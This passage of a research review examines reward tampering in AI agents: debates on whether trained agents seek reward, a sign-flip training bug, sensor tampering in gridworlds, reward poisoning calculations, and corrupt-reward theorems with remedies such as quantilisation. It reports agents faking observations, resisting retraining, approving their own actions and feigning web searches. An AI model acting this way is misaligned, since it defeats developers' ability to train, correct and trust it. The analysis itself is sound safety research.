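Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. In Turner's account, each press strengthens the computations that led to it. Those computations are probably about rubbish and bins, since the robot has not yet learned about the button. Later it becomes capable enough to realize that it could press the button itself. But doing so would train it to care about buttons, and then the rubbish would stay on the floor. A robot that cares about tidying therefore leaves the button alone, just as someone may refuse an addictive drug even though they believe it would feel wonderful.

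Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot is rewarded exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, then selecting for reward is the same as selecting for tidying. Cohen and colleagues also start from a case where the task and the signal coincide, but they infer that the agent will be unsure which one matters and will run a test to find out. Turner sees no reason to expect the agent to seek the signal rather than the task.

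Steven Byrnes reaches a more qualified view in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He considers agents that plan with a learned model of the world. He splits such an agent into a planner, which pursues its current desires, and a simple updating process, which edits those desires whenever the reward differs from what the planner expected. The system as a whole maximises reward, but the planner may desire something other than reward.

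Whether the planner comes to want reward depends on what the updating process credits. Suppose a child eats a sweet for the first time, expecting a reward of 0, and gets 1. The error is 1, and the child comes to desire sweets. After a while the child expects the 1, so the error is 0 and the updating stops. If the child later learns that a signal in the brain accompanies every sweet, that knowledge creates no error, and so no desire for the signal. Credit also tends to go to whatever comes just before the reward, which favours sweets over the signal. Byrnes also suggests that the updating process may tend to credit simple patterns in what the senses report, such as a sweet taste, over abstract knowledge, such as knowing that the signal exists.

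Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak drive for reward, where an agent wants more of it when other things are equal, from a strong drive, where the agent wants nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak drive and expects something similar in agents of this type. He still advises against controlling a robot with a reward button, but doesn't think the robot would necessarily want to grab the button.

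The sweets example also shows how Byrnes's account differs from Cohen's. If an agent held a card in front of the camera and received a 1 when it expected 0.6, this would produce a new error of 0.4, and the updating process might credit the camera. Cohen's agent runs that experiment to find out how to get reward. Byrnes's planner would do so only by accident or for some other motive.

### Replies to the objection

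In an online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, contributors reply that training can produce a network that pursues reward even if the training algorithm does no planning. In one example, only one of two levers gives reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose the left lever. If training stops and the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left forever. A network with memory, trained on many such swaps and given its past rewards as input, switches to the right lever after about five failures, with no further training.

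This network does follow the reward it receives. It would follow false rewards in the same way, since it has no other information about which lever gives a reward. But it only chooses between levers, so the example doesn't show that a network would plan to falsify its reward.

Some systems are built to pursue a reward score. One contributor points to best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Another argues that people also pursue reward, but badly, because they judge a future by a few vivid scenes. On this view, a more rational agent would add up its expected rewards more accurately and pursue them more strictly. The same contributor is less sure that an agent would tamper, because it would need to do a lot of planning before it could tamper safely, and its other motives, such as concern for people, might intervene in the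 meantime.

Cohen also replies with the example of video games. An agent that masters one new game after another must find out what counts as success in each, and reward is its only guide. He therefore limits the argument to advanced agents and accepts that a narrow task may not require reasoning about reward. But a person can be good at many games, study how each one scores points, and still not want points that come from cheating. An agent that is skilled at finding out what earns reward might want reward however it is obtained, or only reward earned without cheating, and its skill is compatible with both goals at least until it gets a chance to cheat.

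Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. The 2022 argument relied on agents forming their goals before they knew about reward. A language model reads about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

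The dispute affects which agents the 2016 theorem covers. Everitt and Hutter's agent maximises its value formula by definition, so Turner's objection doesn't apply to it. But a developer who trains a neural network to approximate that agent may get a network with some other goal. In that case, a proof about the formula is little help in predicting what the network will do to its sensor.

### What each side predicts

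| Situation | Cohen and colleagues | Turner | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could cheaply test whether a false signal pays | It runs the test | It has no particular reason to | It depends on what the agent desires |
| It must choose between a finished task with no reward and a reward with no finished task | It takes the reward | It finishes the task | It weighs any desire for reward against its other desires |
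| People want to retrain it | It resists if it expects less reward | It may resist to protect its goals | It resists by default, unless it has come to approve of the process |

Byrnes expects a planner that understands the process that updates its desires to sabotage that process by default, because with different desires it would no longer pursue its present ones. An agent could therefore seize control of its reward without wanting any reward. This would also be deliberate under Everitt and Hutter's assumption, since the agent has an incentive to do it, but making false rewards worthless to the agent would not remove that incentive.

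The forced choice between task and reward distinguishes the views best. Turner has said that a system would prove the current prediction wrong if it chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and tried to influence the reward signal itself. This behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so. An agent that finds an unintended way to score well would not count, because it may be exploiting a bad judgement while the link stays intact.

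## Can the link break with no deliberate choice?

Everitt and Hutter's argument from effort applies well to agents that would have to search for a way to tamper. It is weaker when a programmer makes a mistake, an intruder alters the rewards, or an agent comes across a false reading by accident while working.

### Faults that nobody chose

Everitt and colleagues imagine a house-cleaning robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. The shower is presumably part of the house, so the robot's ordinary work would take it there even if it weren't looking for a way to alter its reward.

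A fault of this general kind has happened in a real training run. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to continue passages of text in a positive tone. People chose the best of several continuations, and a second network, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices. The language model then learned to write text that the reward model scored highly. To keep it from drifting into high-scoring gibberish, the training also penalised it for departing from ordinary language. In simplified form, it maximised

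r − β · D,

where r is the reward model's score, D measures how far the text departs from what the original language model would write, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Then a reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole expression would give −r + β · D, which rewards the model for abandoning ordinary language and would usually produce incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The description fits an objective of −r − β · D, because the penalty's two reversals cancel out. The model therefore kept writing natural English while aiming for the lowest rating people would give.

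The instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers, who call the result "maximally bad output", were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

This is very close to the inverted sensor in the 2016 paper, where r = −ř. If we treat the people rating the text as the judge, their verdicts were correct, and the more firmly they marked down explicit text, the more strongly the training favoured it. But the language model did nothing to cause the inversion. A simulator can meet all four conditions that isolate its reward code and still have this fault, because isolation keeps the link as the programmers built it, and these programmers had accidentally built it backwards.

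Two more recent faults are harder to classify. OpenAI has described a training bug that rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of a web tool. According to an OpenAI passage that Jayjader quotes on an online forum, the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour at deployment. The other fault involves Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claudius Papirus's video *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor* describes a mathematics problem for which the training data contained a wrong answer. The model repeatedly worked out the correct answer, 24, and then wrote 48.

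Whether these two faults broke the link depends on who counts as the judge. If it is the grading program, the link held, because the model received exactly the reward the program gave, even though that reward was wrong. If it is the developers, who never wanted to reward a pretended search or a wrong sum, the program is part of the channel and the link broke. The reversed sign is a clearer case of a broken link because people had already judged the model's text and the code then reversed their verdicts.

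### Rewards that an outsider alters

In reward poisoning, an outsider changes some of the rewards in order to change what the agent learns. The outsider may not need to change many. Suppose an agent's proper work pays 0.8 and some other action pays 0.2. The agent usually takes the action that has paid better so far, but on 10% of steps it picks one of the two at random, so it takes the worse action on 5% of steps. If the outsider replaces a randomly chosen fraction f of that action's readings with 1, its average reading becomes

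0.2 · (1 − f) + 1 · f = 0.2 + 0.8f,

which exceeds 0.8 once f is above 0.75. That is 75% of the readings for a rare action, but only 3.75% of all readings. Random errors at the same overall rate would leave the order of the two actions unchanged.

To make the proper work look bad, the outsider would have to replace over 75% of that work's readings with 0. That is about 71% of all readings, far more than the smaller attack requires. If the agent continues to learn, the smaller attack also needs many more false readings once it succeeds. The agent then takes the worse action on 95% of steps, and the outsider has to falsify about 71% of all readings to keep it choosing that action.

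An attack on stored training data avoids this upkeep, because the outsider only has to change the records once. Reward models for language models learn from such records, usually pairs of answers with one marked as better. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tests what happens when the records mark harmful answers as better, though it doesn't study attacks. The researchers trained existing reward models further on 1,000 such pairs from either medicine or finance. When judging answers to open-ended questions on general subjects, the models then also preferred harmful ones. Training on 1,000 medical pairs didn't have this effect when both answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as better.

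The researchers also trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on the same harmful pairs. Neither preferred harm nearly as strongly as the reward models did. So bad data may damage a language model more if it goes into the reward model that trains it than if the language model trains on it directly. However, the researchers controlled all 1,000 pairs in the additional training. An outsider would probably control only part of a larger collection, and the experiment doesn't measure how well that would work.

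The 2016 theorem doesn't protect against this. It removes the agent's incentive to falsify its rewards, but such an agent may also have no incentive to guard them. Everitt and Hutter recognise this weakness in one design from their 2018 report, an agent that plans as if its goals could never change. It has no reason to protect its goals against corruption, so it won't defend them from an adversary.

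### Tampering learned by trial and error

An agent can also learn to tamper with its sensor without representing that it has one. Suppose it has two actions. Honest work yields a reward of 0.8, and knocking the sensor produces a reading of 1 but achieves nothing. The agent keeps one estimate per action of the reward it receives, and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. As before, it chooses at random on 10% of steps.

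The agent starts by working, and its estimate for work settles at 0.8. On each step, it has a 10% chance of choosing at random, and half of its random choices are knocks, so it has a 5% chance of knocking the sensor. The first knock comes after about 20 steps on average, and has a 95% chance of coming within 59 steps. The sensor then reads 1, the agent's estimate for knocking becomes 1, and the agent prefers knocking from then on.

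The agent's average reward rises from 0.8 to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99 per step, while the value of its work to the designer falls from 0.8 to 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The program contains only two numbers and a rule for comparing them, so nothing in it represents a sensor, a designer or a false reading.

More cautious learning only delays this. Suppose each reading moves the estimate only part of the way towards the new value, and the estimate for knocking starts at 0.

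| How far each reading moves the estimate | Knocks before the agent prefers knocking | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| All the way | 1 | 20 |
| Half of the way | 3 | 60 |
| 10% of the way | 16 | 320 |
| 1% of the way | 161 | 3,220 |

Trial and error is much less likely to find tampering that takes several steps. If the false reading requires three particular unusual actions in a row, each with a 5% chance, only one attempt in 8,000 will succeed. With five actions, it is one in 3.2 million. An agent that plans could find such a sequence by working out its consequences, but an agent that experiments at random mostly finds tampering that is close to its ordinary behaviour. Everitt and Hutter give a hypothetical example of such tampering, in which a person rewards a robot by pressing a button on its head, and the robot finds that it can get the same reward by banging its head against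 a wall.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind saw two standard learning algorithms learn to tamper in this way. They built a small grid in which an agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their squares. At every step, each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One square contains a bucket. While the agent stands there, every tomato looks watered, as if the bucket were over the agent's head, but the tomatoes continue to dry out. The researchers also kept a score that the agent couldn't see, based on how many tomatoes were actually watered.

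Episodes lasted up to 100 steps. An agent that stood in the bucket throughout would receive the maximum reward at every step, but a tomato that started wet would have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of staying wet for all 100 steps.

Leike and colleagues trained the two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They repeated the training from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs to reduce variation. Both learned to get a high reward but did badly on the hidden score, because they altered their observations instead of watering tomatoes. Neither algorithm plans ahead with a model of the world. Each used a small neural network that took a grid of numbers as input. Rainbow began by moving entirely at random and reduced its random moves to 1% over the first 900,000 steps, so it had many opportunities to walk into the bucket by chance.

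Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test may seem unfair. As far as the agent can tell from its reward, the bucket square might be an ingenious solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler that waters every plant. An agent that reasoned about the world could step off the square and check whether the tomatoes still looked wet, but one that only repeats highly rewarded actions has no reason to check, since it loses reward whenever it leaves the square.

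### How one accident can repeat itself

A false reading does more harm if it makes the next one more likely. In an example from their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter show that this can happen even to an agent with no incentive to seek false data. The agent's rewards come from a learned reward predictor, and the agent scores its plans with the current predictor, which is based only on the data received so far. Future false data can't raise any plan's score, so the agent gains nothing by arranging for it.

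Suppose one of the agent's actions happens to corrupt the data. Whenever the agent takes this action, the next record assigns the maximum reward to taking it again. If the agent does so once, for whatever reason, the predictor learns from the false record and gives the action the highest possible score. The agent then repeats the action, which creates another false record. Unless the rewards that follow are much lower, the agent may repeat the action forever.

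When reward is the only evidence, an ordinary accident can have the same effect. Suppose the predictor scores cleaning at 0.8 and standing in the shower at 0. The robot goes into the shower, the sensor fails, and the predictor receives a 1. If each reading moves a score by a fraction α of the distance to the new value, the shower's new score is

0 + α · (1 − 0) = α.

If the learning rate α is 0.9, the shower scores higher than cleaning, and the robot goes back to the shower. Every visit produces another 1 and brings the score closer to 1. If α is 0.1, the shower scores only 0.1 and the robot returns to cleaning, so a single accident does no lasting damage. But a predictor that learns slowly from false rewards also learns slowly from people's corrections. Everitt and Hutter therefore regard a low learning rate as only a partial remedy, and prefer that the robot be able to receive evidence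 about the shower while it is somewhere else.

The constraint on the 2016 paper's value learner may not break the cycle. Like the chess agent whose sensor fails once after a loss, the robot could see an unexpected 1 in the shower and rule out the true utility function in favour of one that values being there. If it has also learned to expect a 1 in the shower, its two sets of beliefs agree again, and the constraint permits the shower. This can happen even without a candidate utility function that, like u₃ in the chess example, values the sensor reading for its own sake.

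The cycle can also run through people's feedback. Everitt and Hutter imagine an AI that manages a city and uses a web form to learn what residents want. While experimenting with the form's design, it discovers that it can submit ratings itself. It soon approves everything it does, including its own approvals, and the residents' opinions count for less and less.

In a harmless case at OpenAI, an unwanted effect of a reward spread through later training data. The Deep Feed (2026) reports that the company rewarded ChatGPT for a playful style in its "Nerdy" personality, and answers in that style often mentioned goblins and gremlins. Some of these answers entered the examples that OpenAI's models learn to imitate. The habit then spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality, where it grew at nearly the same relative rate. According to Winsome Marketing, a marketing company, the Nerdy personality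 produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT's answers.

The link never broke, since the model received the reward that OpenAI's training gave. The fault was in what that training rewarded. But the case confirms that a reward can influence behaviour well outside the situation in which the developer gave it, once the rewarded behaviour is used as evidence in later training.

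### What remains of "deliberately"

In the tomato experiment, agents tampered with their sensors without planning. For Assumption 15 to be consistent with this result, "deliberately" must cover any action that an agent selects because a changed sensor gives it more reward. The trained agents selected their actions for this reason, so on this reading they aren't counterexamples.

The first visit to the bucket is still a counterexample, because the agent moved at random and had not yet learned that going there would raise its reward. The same is true of the first knock in the two-action example. An agent that has to learn about the world by experiment will sometimes alter its sensor before it has any incentive to, and what it finds then gives it the incentive. Faults and intruders are counterexamples on every useful reading of the assumption, because the agent may play no part in them. So Assumption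 15 is at best a rule of thumb that a sensor is usually sound if the agent has nothing to gain from changing it.

A defender can reply that accidents which don't favour the agent are usually noticed and corrected. An agent with a dead sensor stops improving, and one with a scrambled sensor behaves strangely. Developers investigate, and the agent has no reason to hide the fault or resist the repair. It may have a reason to help if the accident lowers its reward. Leike and colleagues similarly say that an agent that seeks more reward has an incentive to overcome obstacles to getting it, but no incentive to correct a faulty reward function.

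This is a reasonable defence of Assumption 15 for everyday faults, but whether people notice a fault depends on what they can see. The reversed sign did favour the agent, in the sense that the worst text now earned the highest reward. The researchers noticed it anyway because the text was so bad. They could have noticed sooner, and they suggest letting anyone who rates the text halt training, much as Toyota workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

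In the same project, Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise text, and they missed a less obvious problem. The models learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries on one set of texts and 98% on another. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time. The raters' judgement was at fault, and the link was sound. But the ratings looked excellent, and the researchers did not detect and penalise the copying during training. OpenAI was also slow to trace the goblins. Winsome Marketing reports that GPT-5.5 launched with the habit before the company had found the cause.

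Repairing a sensor also doesn't immediately undo what the agent has learned from it. Suppose engineers fix the sensor in the two-action example, so that knocking it now gives a reading of 0. If each reading moves the agent's estimate by 10%, the estimate falls from 1 to below 0.8 after three more knocks, and the agent goes back to work. If the agent instead averages all its past readings and has already knocked the sensor 1,000 times, it needs 251 readings of 0 before it prefers work again. The value learner in the 2016 model never recovers on its own, because no later reward can restore a utility function the agent has ruled out. Its designers would have to notice the false reading, repair the sensor and restore the agent's earlier beliefs.

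## What can an agent learn if the assumption is dropped?

An agent that can't rely on its sensor has to work out what the designer values from rewards that may be false. Everitt and colleagues (2017) study this problem without the deliberate-delusion assumption, allowing false rewards from any cause, including bugs, broken sensors, bad judgement and tampering. They prove that no agent can do much better than guess unless another assumption replaces the dropped one, and then show how much an agent can learn if only a limited number of states give false rewards.

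### True reward, observed reward and regret

Their model is a corrupt reward Markov decision process. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, it has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a probability for each way an action can move the agent between states. Each state s also has a true reward from 0 to 1, which the agent never sees. What it sees is

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s),

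where C_s is the corruption function for that state. For the robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower, C_s turns every true reward into 1 there. Where the sensor works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. The agent always knows which state it is in, but not which states are corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than it could have got by knowing all the true rewards from the start and acting optimally. Suppose the true reward is 0.8 per step for cleaning and 0 for standing in the shower. A robot that stays in the shower observes a reward of 1 at every step, but its regret is 0.8 per step. Its worst-case regret is its regret in the possible world where that regret is highest.

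### Mirror-image worlds

The impossibility proof pairs every world with a mirror image, in which each true reward x becomes 1 − x. Each corruption function C_s is replaced with one that reverses this change before applying C_s, so C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The observed rewards are therefore the same in both worlds, because C′_s(1 − x) = C_s(x). Here are the two worlds for the robot.

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward | True reward in the mirror image |
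|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the opposite world, the shower reading is accurate and the cleaning reading is false. The robot sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, however long it explores.

Suppose it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world. It then earns t − G in the mirror image, because its two true rewards add up to 1 at every step. Let M be the highest total that any behaviour could earn in the original world, and m the lowest. The highest total in the mirror image is t − m. The robot's regret is therefore

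M − G in the original world, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image.

These add up to M − m whatever the robot does, so its regret in at least one of the worlds is (M − m)/2 or more. The worst possible behaviour in the original world has a regret of M − m. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the greatest regret any agent could have.

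In the example, M is 0.8t and m is 0. A robot that always cleans has no regret in the original world but a regret of 0.8t in the mirror image, and one that always showers has the reverse. The best a robot can do is split its time equally between cleaning and showering, which gives a regret of 0.4t in both worlds.

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) turns the argument into a game with two buttons, one of which earns a point. A scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds the reports flip, either because the buttons have swapped or because the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of every result. Both explanations fit every later report, so playing longer doesn't show which is true.

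The theorem depends on allowing every possible reward function and every possible corruption function, so a designer who wants an agent to learn from reward has to rule some of them out. Assumption 15 rules out every sensor alteration that the agent didn't deliberately cause.

### Why treating reward as evidence isn't enough

Everitt and colleagues instead assume that some states are known to be safe, such as those in a laboratory where engineers have checked the sensor, and that at most q of the remaining states, which they call risky, are corrupt. They considered assuming a limit on the size of the errors, but the errors that worry them are large. For instance, the shower makes a true reward of 0 appear as 1.

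The agent's task is also assumed to be easy. The agent can reach any state from any other and stay there, and high rewards are common. For any number δ from 0 to 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of at least 0.5.

Even so, Theorem 16 shows that two natural agents can do almost as badly as possible. One maximises observed reward. The other starts with a probability for each possible world, including worlds with corrupt states, uses observed reward only as evidence, and maximises expected true reward. In the worst case, both have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states.

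The proof makes the agent's favourite state the worst one. Suppose there are five risky states and up to two may be corrupt.

| State | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward if no state is corrupt | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward if A and E are corrupt | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The agent visits all five states and observes the same rewards in both worlds. If it considers corruption unlikely, it settles in E. When A and E are corrupt, it earns 0.2 per step in E but could have earned 1 in A, so its regret is 0.8, or 1 − 1/5. An agent whose prior favoured D would do just as badly in a world where A and D are corrupt. With 100 risky states, the regret could reach 0.99. The safe states don't help, because in the proof they all have the lowest reward.

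This is a worst case, and an agent that faced a few corrupt states scattered at random would usually do much better. But high false readings do the most damage because they attract the agent, which is why the shower, whose false reading is the highest in the house, is a problem.

The theorem weakens the hope behind value reinforcement learning, that an agent will serve the designer's values if it treats reward as evidence about them. In the theorem, the agent that treats reward as evidence stays in E because it believes E is good, and none of its observations can correct that belief. It stays there even though it has no desire for false rewards.

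Everitt and colleagues didn't test the constrained agent from the 2016 paper, so the theorem doesn't directly refute that design. But the constraint is unlikely to help in this example, because once the agent has learned to expect a reward of 1 in E, staying there passes the check. The constraint may let the robot return to the shower for the same reason. In the 2016 argument, only Assumption 15 rules out the world where E is corrupt, provided the agent didn't deliberately corrupt it.

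### Feedback from somewhere else

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns about a state's reward only while in that state. If the shower produces a false reward of 1, no reading taken elsewhere can contradict it. With decoupled feedback, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, s₁ and s₂, each with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one of the states is corrupt.

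| Type of feedback | Rewards reported in s₁ | Rewards reported in s₂ | Possible true rewards of s₁ and s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | s₁ is 0 | s₂ is 1 | 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 |
| Decoupled | s₁ is 0, s₂ is 1 | s₁ is 0, s₂ is 1 | 0 and 1 |

With ordinary feedback, either reading could be false, but with decoupled feedback the two sets of reports agree, so they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, which the agent knows isn't the case.

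If the reports disagreed, however, the agent couldn't tell which to believe, so the general theorem needs stronger conditions. An agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each state's reward from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. Reports from a safe state are always correct. Among more than 2q reports, at most q are wrong, so the majority are right. Under the same conditions, the average regret of the evidence-using agent falls towards zero over time.

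Learning could still be extremely slow. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random until it has seen every state's reward from every state that reports it, and the bound on its expected time is

4 · D · A^(2D) · S³ steps,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and D the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. For a five-by-five grid with five actions, D is 8 and the bound is about 76 quadrillion steps. A sensible explorer would be far faster, but the theorem guarantees only that the time is finite.

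How well a real learning method meets the condition depends on where its evidence comes from. Stories about human life can describe almost any situation, and the agent can receive them almost anywhere, so they could provide many independent reports. A supervisor could also evaluate risky situations while the agent is back in the laboratory.

Watching what a person does is less reliable, because their actions mostly reveal the value of states they could soon reach. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that always perceives a person in s₂ as trying to stay there, even though the person leaves half the time. The person may want to stay but succeed only half the time, or they may want to leave and succeed half the time, while the agent misperceives what they are trying to do. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the agent considers misperception less likely, it concludes that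 the person likes s₂, so the agent stays there forever, even though the person may dislike it.

Decoupled feedback can correct for a broken sensor but not for a consistently mistaken supervisor, because the majority vote also requires that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report. If a supervisor wrongly approves of the shower, every report from that supervisor about it will be wrong in the same way, and collecting more won't help.

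Finally, the agent has to draw the right conclusion from the extra evidence. Nik Khah tested whether language models do this in the two-button game. The prompt included one verified record, which gave the true result of a round alongside the scorekeeper's report. A scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round, so one record is enough to show whether the scorekeeper is lying. Qwen2.5-72B caught every lying scorekeeper, but it called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when neither the buttons nor the reports had changed. It made no such mistakes when the prompt stated the answer, so it had understood the question. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so newer models that reason first may do better.

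### Choosing at random among good states

For cases where reward is the only feedback available, Everitt and colleagues adapt quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor. Their agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of which may be corrupt, and the reward threshold δ is about 0.968. Since high rewards are common, at least 32 states reach it. The agent therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt state, and otherwise earns at least 0.968 per step. On average it earns at least about 0.94, so its regret is at most about 0.06.

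In general, with N states of which at most q are corrupt, the agent's average true reward is at least

δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ) · N)).

A higher threshold raises the reward from an honest state but leaves fewer states to choose from, which makes the corrupt one a likelier pick. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), for which

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

| Share of states that may be corrupt | Best threshold | Maximum regret per step |
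|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Under the same conditions, the agents in Theorem 16 can have a regret close to 1 because they always go to a predictable state, which in the worst case is corrupt. An agent that chooses randomly among many good states is unlikely to land on a corrupt one.

Adding random actions to an ordinary agent doesn't have the same effect. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with a false reading of 1. An agent that acts at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser chooses between the two states instead of the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of picking the honest one.

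Quantilisation works best when honest behaviour scores almost as well as cheating. In the boat-racing game, circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. Everitt and colleagues estimate that a quantiliser would have to give up about that much observed reward to choose among many ways of winning. But few real tasks let an agent earn a high reward by staying in one state. A more general version of quantilisation chooses among patterns of behaviour that draw reward from different states, but its guarantee is often much weaker, and Everitt and colleagues consider it too demanding to implement.

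### The gridworld test

Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler quantiliser on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The quantiliser in the table used a threshold of 0.8. The last column shows the calculated average it would earn if it chose evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

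| Goal tiles | Q-learning: observed | Q-learning: true | Quantiliser: observed | Quantiliser: true | Even choice: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.923 | 0.0085 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.944 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.0092 | 0.915 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, the quantiliser observed slightly less reward than Q-learning but earned over 80 times as much true reward.

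With one goal tile, the quantiliser earned 0.049, almost as bad a result as Q-learning's. Choosing between the goal and the corrupt tile with equal probability would have earned about 0.45, so having few good tiles doesn't fully account for the low result, which Everitt and colleagues don't explain. With a lower threshold of 0.2, the quantiliser earned 0.378. Results also varied widely between runs, because a quantiliser that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

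The grid doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition that high rewards are common, because most tiles are worth only 0.1. The experiment therefore illustrates the idea but doesn't test the bound.

### When an altered sensor stays altered

The 2017 results work best when a few fixed places give false readings. The chess agent that reprograms its sensor is a harder case, because it then gets false readings everywhere it goes.

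To describe this in the 2017 model, the state has to include a flag for whether the sensor has changed. Each tile on the grid then has two versions, one with a working sensor and one with an altered sensor. The 25 tiles become 50 states, of which 25 are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues don't do this calculation, but with half the states corrupt, their bound for the quantiliser gives

1 − (1 − √0.5)² ≈ 0.91.

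So it guarantees a true reward of only about 0.09 per step. Majority voting fails too, because it needs reports from more than 2q states, which here means more than 50, and there are only 50 states.

If the change to the sensor is permanent, even the weak bound no longer applies, because the theorem requires the agent to be able to reach every state from every other. The quantiliser explores by visiting every state, including those with an altered sensor, so it would ruin its own sensor and be unable to undo the damage. A safe state in the laboratory could let the agent determine the true rewards only if the agent could return there with its sensor repaired.

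An agent that knew which value of the flag meant a working sensor could ignore the other half of its readings. But in 2016 Everitt and Hutter wanted to avoid having to recognise an altered sensor from an agent's internal representation, because this seemed too hard. Everitt and colleagues leave corruption that the agent can influence as an open question, and give the delusion box as an example.

The 2016 paper's consistency constraint gives an agent a reason not to alter its sensor, but doesn't help it recognise a fault it encounters by accident. Decoupled feedback and quantilisation, from the 2017 paper, help with scattered faults but can fail once the agent has permanently altered its sensor. Later designs are mostly other attempts to remove the incentive to tamper.

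### Judging plans by the current reward function

An ordinary agent that can change its reward function scores each future state with whatever function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, analyse an alternative that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the agent scores every future state with its present function. If θ_t stands for the settings of the reward function at time t, an agent choosing an action at time k maximises

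Σ R(S_t; θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; θ_t), summed over future times t.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an ordinary agent gains by changing its settings so that two rocks and a diamond are worth 3. Suppose an agent instead uses its initial function, which rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. It scores two rocks and a diamond at 2 − 1 = 1 whether or not it changes the settings, so it gains nothing directly by changing them.

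Such an agent still avoids the user if it foresees that a correction would change its later actions. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that plans as if it would always pursue its present goal. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to change the settings itself. In the grid, it lets the user correct its reward function and then gathers diamonds as intended.

This second agent needs a reward function that meets two conditions. The function must affect the world only through the agent's own actions. Otherwise, the agent might change it to convince others that it would cooperate with them, for example. The function must also score only the state of the world, not the future reward function.

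A sound reward function can still receive false information, such as from a camera with a photograph in front of it. Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to base reward on everything the agent has done and observed. In a version of the grid where the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, such a function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, then one to the right, and then stops. But a designer who knew exactly what the agent should do could program that behavior directly.

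The other remedy, following Hibbard, bases reward on what the agent believes about the world. The agent then gains nothing by putting a photograph in front of the camera if it knows that it is a photograph. However, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may gain by forming beliefs that the function misinterprets. The agent's observations must also sometimes show whether it has made progress.

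### Asking about one action while taking another

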